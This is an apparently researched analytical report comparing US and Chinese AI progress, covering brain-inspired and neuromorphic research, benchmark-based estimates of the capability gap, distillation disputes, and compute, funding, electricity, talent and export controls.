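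Hannas and Chang cite a survey of Chinese AI scientists in which 74% thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. Among specialists in brain-inspired AI, the share was 83%. The survey was done before ChatGPT came out, and specialists tend to think well of their own field.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* followed with a larger count, covering 2018 to 2022. The researchers listed a dozen abilities or techniques that might help AI become more general, such as common sense, memory, embodiment and brain-like hardware. They searched for these in Chinese and English, had an expert assess the results, and then used the best papers' authors to find more. They found 850 papers, of which 105 fitted more than one topic. Another 61 discussed AGI without tackling a particular problem. The papers had over 2,000 authors, and 245 of the main authors appeared on two or more.

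This is convincing evidence that many capable Chinese scientists work on problems related to AGI. It doesn't show how large a share of Chinese AI they represent, because the researchers picked the papers by hand and set aside thousands on self-driving cars, surveillance and other routine applications. They did not run the same search on American papers, so the total can't be used to compare the two countries. CSET also used the label "brain-inspired" loosely, applying it to papers that aimed at a human mental skill even when their methods were ordinary machine learning, and it left many papers on brain-computer interfaces for a separate study.

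CSET also credits five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. That share is probably too high, because CSET added up the institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua would count twice. Many researchers also belong to two of the five, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the academy's university.

Like the earlier censuses of AGI projects, the collection also came too early to include DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

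### How a spiking neuron works

In most AI models, an artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. A spiking neuron, like a real one, either sends a pulse or stays silent. It keeps a running total, called its potential, which leaks away over time:

V(t) = λ × V(t − 1) + Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 if input i has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, and λ is the share of the potential that remains after each time step. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero.

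Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and every pulse adds 0.6. One pulse is not enough to make the neuron fire. If a second arrives two steps later, the first has decayed to 0.49, so the total is 1.09 and the neuron fires. If the second arrives nine steps later, the first has decayed to 0.23, so the total is only 0.83 and the neuron doesn't fire. The neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number.

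Pulses can save energy because each input is either 0 or 1, so the neuron doesn't need to multiply. It only adds the weights of the inputs that fired. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that, on an older type of chip, a 32-bit multiplication used 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an addition 0.9. An ordinary neuron with 1,000 inputs would then need about 4,600 picojoules for each output. A spiking neuron would need about 280 if 31% of its inputs fired, a sixteenth as much. But a pulse carries much less information than a number. If the network needed ten time steps to give an equally good answer, each neuron would use about 2,800 picojoules and lose most of the advantage.

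Spiking networks are also hard to train. Backpropagation relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the output, but a tiny change usually makes no difference to whether a spiking neuron fires. Researchers work around this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is laid out somewhat like a brain. Ordinary processors keep most of their data in separate memory, and fetching it often takes more energy than the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip divides its neurons among many small cores and stores each core's connection strengths beside it. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message with that neuron's address to the cores that need it, and the other cores can stay idle.

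A method that needs fewer calculations could help China, because export controls cut it off from the best chips and the machines that make them. The older designs China can manufacture use more energy for each calculation and give off more heat, so such a method would get more out of them. The lower electricity use would matter less, since China is adding power stations much faster than the United States.

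Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, which Shi Luping's group described in *Nature* in 2019, was the first of the Chinese systems to become famous abroad. It runs both spiking and ordinary neural networks. The group mounted one chip on a bicycle, which balanced, steered round obstacles, followed a person and responded to spoken commands. On the group's own test networks, the chip did at least 12 times as much work per unit of energy as an Nvidia graphics processor. The title of the *Nature* paper presents the chip as a step towards AGI, but the bicycle demonstration fell far short of general intelligence.

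In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a computer with 960 neuromorphic chips and over two billion spiking neurons. It uses about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Intel had delivered a similar machine, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2024. Hala Point has 1,152 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. IBM had a working neuromorphic chip, TrueNorth, in 2014.

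| System | Built by | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 2014 | IBM | 1 million | 256 million | 256 |
| Tianjic, 2019 | Tsinghua University | 40,000 | 10 million | 250 |
| Hala Point, 2024 | Intel | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | Zhejiang University | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 |
| Human brain | – | 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | 1,000 to 12,000 |

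Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Hala Point but fewer connections, so neither country has a clear lead in size. It is named after the macaque, whose brain has about six billion neurons and far more connections per neuron than the machine. The Zhejiang team used Darwin Monkey to simulate animal brains and to run a DeepSeek model on reasoning and mathematics problems. These runs demonstrated the hardware, but the ability to reason came from the language model, which DeepSeek had trained in the usual way.

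### SpikingBrain

The closest thing to a test against ordinary language models is SpikingBrain, which the Institute of Automation released in September 2025. Its developers built the smaller of its two models, which has 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and most of SpikingBrain's knowledge came from that training. The developers then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. Some news reports marvelled that this was under 2% of the usual amount, but that figure leaves out Qwen2.5's training.

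SpikingBrain lost some of the ability of the Qwen model it came from. It scored about 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with about 74% for the Qwen model and around 90% for the best models of 2025. The larger version of SpikingBrain, with 76 billion parameters, performed about as well as open-weight models from 2023.

Given four million tokens, SpikingBrain began its answer more than 100 times sooner than a standard model would. A standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples the work. SpikingBrain instead keeps a running summary, a method called linear attention, which doesn't need spikes. Moonshot AI uses a version of it in its models.

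About 69% of the possible spikes did not fire, which is where the 31% in the energy calculation comes from. But the developers ran the model on graphics processors from MetaX, a Shanghai company, and such processors gain little when spikes don't fire. The reported energy savings are therefore estimates for hardware that would take advantage of this. The developers did show that hundreds of Chinese-designed processors could train a fairly large model for weeks without trouble, which matters to China whether or not the brain-inspired design contributed.

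Americans have run a similar experiment on a neuromorphic chip. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as a standard model on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. These gains are useful, but the model was only about a twentieth of the size of the smaller SpikingBrain.

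### What should move a forecast

A brain-inspired system would deserve attention from forecasters if it matched a current frontier model on difficult tests after learning from scratch with much less compute. Its developers would need to measure the energy used by the whole system, including training, and show that the advantage holds as the model grows, because many ideas that help small networks stop helping large ones. Outsiders would also need to repeat the result. None of the systems above comes close to meeting these conditions.

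Even a breakthrough might affect when AGI is built more than which country builds it first. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a method that cut the compute needed for AGI to a tenth would bring AGI forward by about a year. If everyone could use the method, the country with the most chips would gain the most. The method would help China build AGI first only if China could keep it to itself or if it needed something China has and its rivals lack.

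China would find it difficult to keep a brain-inspired design secret. Hannas and Chang dismiss the complaint that China is weak in basic theory on the grounds that "theory cannot be embargoed", so Chinese scientists can use what others discover. American scientists can also use Chinese discoveries, and the Chinese groups behind Tianjic and SpikingBrain published their designs. The embodied route, in which AI learns through robots, is harder to copy because a rival would need the robots as well as the paper. Evidence that experience in the physical world makes a model better at unrelated work, such as mathematics or programming, would be a stronger reason to raise the estimated chance that China builds AGI first than a new record for the number of artificial neurons in a system.

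## How large is the gap between American and Chinese models?

Most Chinese laboratories build the same kind of model as their American rivals, so outsiders can give both the same tests. In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese model four to nine months behind the best American one, but analysts at Stanford and Bloomberg described the gap as closed or at a record low. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

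An analyst can measure the gap by counting how often people prefer each model's answers, comparing test scores, or working out how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. The same two models can look almost equal by one method and far apart by another.

### Which answers people prefer

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains the best-known statement that the gap has "effectively closed". The statement relies on ratings from Arena, a website where visitors type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference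 by the lower rating gives the widely quoted American lead of 2.7%.

That percentage means very little, because the zero on a chess-style scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would drop to 1.6% without any model changing. It is more useful to convert the 39 points into the chance that a voter prefers the American answer:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Leaving out ties, Claude would win about 56 votes in 100. In February 2025 the best American model led DeepSeek's R1 by only five points, enough to win just under 51 votes in 100. By this measure the gap was small in 2026 but larger than a year earlier.

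Arena votes hide differences on hard problems, because two models may write equally good holiday itineraries and few visitors can tell which of two long proofs is wrong. Votes also reflect taste. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Arena voters ranked it above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, but one kind of programming is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

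### What the tests show

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, while the best Chinese open-weight models scored 44 to 46. Days later, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the American lead had shrunk to 3%, from about 9% in May. Its analyst Robert Lea used a different benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Still, only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

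The choice of tests can produce a difference this large. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and compared it with American models on nine benchmarks. These are the results for V4 Pro and the strongest American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
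| Three mathematics contests | Competition problems | 96–100% | 96–97% | 0–3 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
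| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The gap was much wider on the harder tests, including the two whose questions are not public, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, than on the mathematics contests. Both models solved nearly every contest problem, so the contests could no longer show a large difference.

CAISI combined the results using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 13. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

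Rankings are less informative than scores because one batch of releases can rearrange them. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

A claim from July 2026 that six of the top ten models were Chinese needs even more care, because "top" could mean the most capable or the most used. The count fits a ranking by use better than the rankings of ability above. Usage rankings typically count how much text each model processes, and developers send a lot of routine work to the cheapest adequate model. Chinese models do well on price. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Heavy use matters commercially but is poor evidence of who is closest to AGI.

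The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Part of that growth came from a change in the index's method, because the Chinese models did somewhat worse on the benchmarks Artificial Analysis added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

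### Turning a score into a delay

A lead is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of capability and the other's reaching it. It is easier to interpret than a gap in points, but it has to be calculated. Two models from April 2026 can serve as an example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, sets GPT-5 at 150. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.35. The difference of 7.75 points, or 4.9% of the American score, can sound like a near tie.

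The first American model in Epoch AI's data to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45. It came out on 18 November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6, so by this method China was five months behind.

The other method uses the rate of progress. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so

7.75 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.6 months.

The answers differ because scores rise in jumps. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, and no American model in the data scored between it and Gemini 3 Pro. If scores had risen steadily between the two, the American frontier would have passed 151.6 in late September, nearly seven months before Kimi K2.6 did. "Less than 5% behind" and "five to seven months behind" are therefore both fair descriptions of the same gap.

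These estimates in months are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. The length of the lag also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Models that don't reason step by step before answering have improved by only six points a year, and at that pace a gap of 7.75 points would be a delay of more than 15 months. If progress speeds up, a lead measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

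Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The two estimates support each other, but they aren't fully independent because both use publicly released models and some of the same well-known benchmarks.

CAISI has repeatedly found strong Chinese models to be behind the leading American ones. It reached this conclusion in November 2025 about Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time, and in July 2026 about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the best open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026).

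Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evidence of this kind has had surprisingly little effect on opinion in Washington. People there keep describing China as catching up, she writes, partly because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole picture. She is right about the measurements, but a country that stays seven months behind can still be catching up in a practical sense if its models become good enough for work they couldn't do before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) contend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. This makes Chinese companies stronger competitors, though it doesn't move them closer to building AGI first.

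### Hacking as a separate case

The most detailed joint government tests cover only cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

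K3 did worse still on a set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models could take full control of the target in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. The institutes call these results preliminary, and their overall estimate for K3 is based on this set alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing what the models can do, and the public versions will do less for a user.

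These results came a week after the release that had supposedly nearly erased the American lead. K3 was excellent at building web pages but well behind at breaking into networks, so no single number could accurately describe its abilities.

### Chinese models and open models

Many published figures measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, not between countries. People confuse the two because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American. But ByteDance keeps its strongest models closed, and so does Alibaba with some of its own, while OpenAI, Google and other American developers have released open-weight models.

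In Stanford HAI's figures for March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model, which was closed, and 49 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that gap at three months. These two estimates don't show that China has cut its average delay from seven months to three or four, because they cover different periods and some of the leading open-weight models were American, especially Meta's Llama, until Chinese laboratories took the lead.

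Tom's Hardware treats an estimate of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier as the gap between "Eastern and Western" models. The estimate, from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was three to six months. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but this is a guess about the effects of tighter chip rules and obstacles to copying, not a measurement. It also mentions an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in "intelligence". This appears to be the result in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applies only to hacking skills.

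### Tuning to the test

A developer can raise a model's scores without making it better in general, for instance by training it on questions that resemble the test or by publishing only the benchmarks on which it does well. V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but matched one released about eight months earlier on the benchmarks that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results. The choice of tests accounted for about six months of apparent progress. This does not mean that DeepSeek cheated, since companies naturally report the tests they have worked towards, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond.

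Kimi K3's launch followed a similar pattern. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind both models, so Moonshot's list made it look only slightly better than it was.

American companies do this too. Meta was criticised in 2025 for using specialised versions of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboards, though it disputed the charge. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that training on more Arena-style data improves results on Arena-style tests, so a high rating may partly reflect training on similar data. A review of nine popular benchmarks also found that up to 42% of the questions in one of them were invalid.

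The evaluators have interests as well. CAISI belongs to an agency whose stated aims include securing and advancing "American leadership in AI", which is a reason for others to repeat its tests. But Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, finds similar lags between American and Chinese models.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these comparisons date a model from its release, although the laboratory may have finished it months before. Suppose an American laboratory holds its models back for four months, a Chinese one for one month, and the public gap is eight months. The gap between the dates on which they finished training is then

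8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months.

Outsiders don't know how long laboratories hold finished models before releasing them, and the time varies from model to model. American laboratories have recently had strong reasons to wait, because they worry about what their models can do in cyber-attacks. A Chinese company that needs attention and customers has more reason to release quickly. If both tendencies hold, the public figures understate the American lead in building models, but are more accurate about the gap between the models people in each country can use.

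### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many requests, such as programming problems, saves the answers and any reasoning it displays, and then trains its own model to produce similar text. This costs far less than working out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into small ones, so the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

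In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Moonshot faced the same suspicion over Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

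If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's figures had 10,000 tokens, they would total 160 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, over 100 times as many. Distillation on that scale could not replace ordinary training, but it could matter a great deal in the final stages, when a model that already knows a lot learns to reason through problems and use tools.

K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain its weakness at developing exploits. This makes sense, because the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy. But K3 might equally be weak at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) considers a similar question, how such a small model could match leading American ones. Its simplest explanation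 is that Z.ai is very good at this work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone.

A follower can copy only what already exists, which matters more to a forecast of who will be first than whether copying is unfair. If distillation explains much of China's progress, a steady delay of seven months is weak evidence of how Chinese laboratories would do without American models to learn from. They would also fall further behind if those models became harder to copy. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. If distillation explains only a little of China's progress, the seven-month delay is much better evidence that a Chinese laboratory could take the lead.

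### Europe and everyone else

The best-placed company outside the United States and China is probably Mistral, in Paris. It was the only company from outside those two countries among the eight whose Arena ratings Stanford HAI compared. Its rating was 1,416 in March 2026, so voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to its best model about 62% of the time. Mistral was also slightly behind DeepSeek and further behind Alibaba. On Epoch AI's index, its Medium 3 model scored about 135 in May 2025, and OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level eight months earlier.

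Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. Epoch AI states that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States, but its data for that comparison list Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model when it came out in November 2025, so by those labels Britain shared the lead. Epoch AI's 2026 data list the same model under the United States only.

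## Do chips, money, electricity and people decide the order?

Test scores measure existing models. To guess whether the gap of about seven months will grow or shrink, forecasters look at the inputs to later models, such as the chips companies are ordering now. The United States has far more compute and money than China, China is adding far more electricity, and both have many excellent researchers.

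### From compute to months

The usual model is a multiplication:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of methods.

Efficiency here means how much calculation a developer's methods save compared with some fixed older method. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a Chinese one can afford only 10²⁶. To draw level, the Chinese laboratory needs methods that are ten times as efficient. Methods at the frontier have improved about threefold a year, so it would have to be

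log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

ahead in methods. This is a lot to ask in a field where researchers publish, change jobs and study one another's models.

If the two laboratories have equally good methods and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the other's compute would be about a year behind. Each further halving of its compute would add about three and a half months.

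The two factors aren't really independent. Researchers find better methods by training many experimental models, which takes chips, so a lab short of chips will probably find fewer improvements. The formula also leaves out what a follower gains from distillation.

### Compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. At the start of 2019 the shares were about 70% and 20%. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that republishes Epoch AI's figures, puts the data's coverage at 10–20% of the world total, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

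Using customs records and Chinese chip production, Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, about 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a similar share, 11% measured by electrical power, based on ownership figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Those figures don't count smuggled chips.

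A ratio of 72 to 10 is a sevenfold shortage. With equal methods, the formula gives a delay of ten months, longer than the average of seven that Epoch AI measured. The measured delay may be shorter because Chinese laboratories have somewhat better methods, gain from distillation or get a larger share of their country's chips. The last is quite possible, because Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to the top laboratories, so China could narrow the gap by giving more of its chips to its best laboratory.

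Despite the chip shortage, China can train models on last year's American scale, but with far fewer attempts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If its chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, it could repeat the largest training run of 2025, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in six months. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the capacity and could do it in under two weeks.

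Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output equals 880,000 H100s, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with only Chinese memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If China's overall shortage grew from sevenfold to 25-fold, roughly the present ratio between the two companies' output, the formula would add about six months to the delay.

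No third country comes close in compute. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in scientific supercomputers but now have marginal shares of AI clusters, according to Epoch AI, and Europe 2031 projects a European share of only about 5% in 2031. Taiwan and South Korea matter more as suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. A war over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

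### Money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI figures cited in *US vs China*. Capital spending by large companies is similarly unequal. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Adding the yearly average of Alibaba's plan brings the total to about $41 billion, a sixteenth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned.

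The Chinese total is uncertain because much of the money comes from the state in forms that these figures miss. Local governments run investment funds and offer cheap land and electricity, and state-owned telephone companies build data centres. ByteDance and Huawei are not publicly traded, so they disclose less than Alibaba does. Some official announcements also count the same money twice, or describe loans that a bank may never make. Martin Beraja and colleagues estimated that government funds invested $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, so counting it would narrow the gap but not close it.

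American companies can also pay for more of their spending out of sales. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did together.

The richest contenders outside the United States and China are the Gulf states and the European Union. The EU announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, but most of this was to come from private companies that had not yet spent it. Abu Dhabi already has money to invest, but its fund MGX has put some of it into OpenAI and xAI, which helps the United States.

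### Electricity

China added about 540 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States about 53 GW, according to the two governments' energy agencies. The tenfold difference overstates China's advantage, because about four-fifths of the new Chinese capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. China's electricity use rose by almost 500 terawatt-hours that year, equal to the output of about 56 GW running day and night.

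AI chips need very little of this power. A recent Huawei chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need roughly 2.2 GW. China has enough power for many times more chips than it can make or buy. This surplus lets it run large numbers of inefficient chips with little concern about electricity costs.

American companies have the opposite problem, which is getting electricity for their chips soon enough. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, at about 2 kilowatts each, need around 12 GW before cooling, and most go to the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. Some companies avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines beside the data centre, as xAI did in Memphis. This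 costs more, but electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company can usually afford it.

Other countries also have electricity to offer. France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, enough to supply about 10 GW continuously. Abu Dhabi is building a campus that is eventually meant to use 5 GW. The campus is largely for American companies, so its models would be mostly American even though the machines would be in the Gulf.

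### People

MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. In 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China, so China was now keeping or attracting back many more of the people it trained. Among the top 2% of researchers, 57% still worked in the United States and 12% in China, with Britain third.

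These counts miss more and more of the relevant work, because companies now publish little about how they build their best models. The counts also give a doctoral student the same weight as the person who designs a frontier training run.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. The fall will matter more in the future than it does now, because most of those who came earlier are still there. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025. If few people replace those who retire or leave, the shortage of researchers will grow over years. That may be too slow to matter if AGI arrives around 2030.

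### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers still needed so many chips.

R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, so most of the compute went into V3. It has 37 billion parameters active for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each parameter takes about 6 FLOP per token, so

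6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1. Five months later, DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat it on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek made up the difference with better methods, including a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token.

This contradicts the crude rule that whoever has the most chips has the best model, but it fits the multiplication well, because an efficient laboratory should be able to beat a wasteful one. Meta was also easy to beat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's cost was about in line with the general fall in prices, and that American laboratories had made similar gains. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but later events mostly support him. DeepSeek published its methods, its rivals could use them on many more chips, and by April 2026 DeepSeek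 was about eight months behind.

Compute has been the best predictor so far of which country has the frontier models. Electricity supply and the number of researchers a country trains would both have pointed to China. Money, like compute, points to the United States, but mostly because it buys chips. Companies that have money but can't buy the chips, as in China, have stayed behind. The evidence is thin because there are only two serious contenders, and compute is a much worse predictor of which company will lead. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of these, only Google was building models that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

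### Export controls

If compute matters most, the American government can affect the order by limiting what China can buy. Its export controls cover advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines needed to make them. They have changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines. Nvidia designs slower versions to stay within the rules. |
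| October 2023 | The limits widen to cover those versions, including the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory joins the list. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes its AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world. Nobody ever enforces it. |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, another chip designed for China, then relents. Beijing restricts imports of it. |
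| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% charge. |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China. |

The H200 decision could have greatly increased China's supply of compute. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, which would have exceeded Huawei's total output for the year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

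Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At about $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, roughly enough for another Horinger. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for selling to China, had left the week before.

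### Smuggled and rented chips

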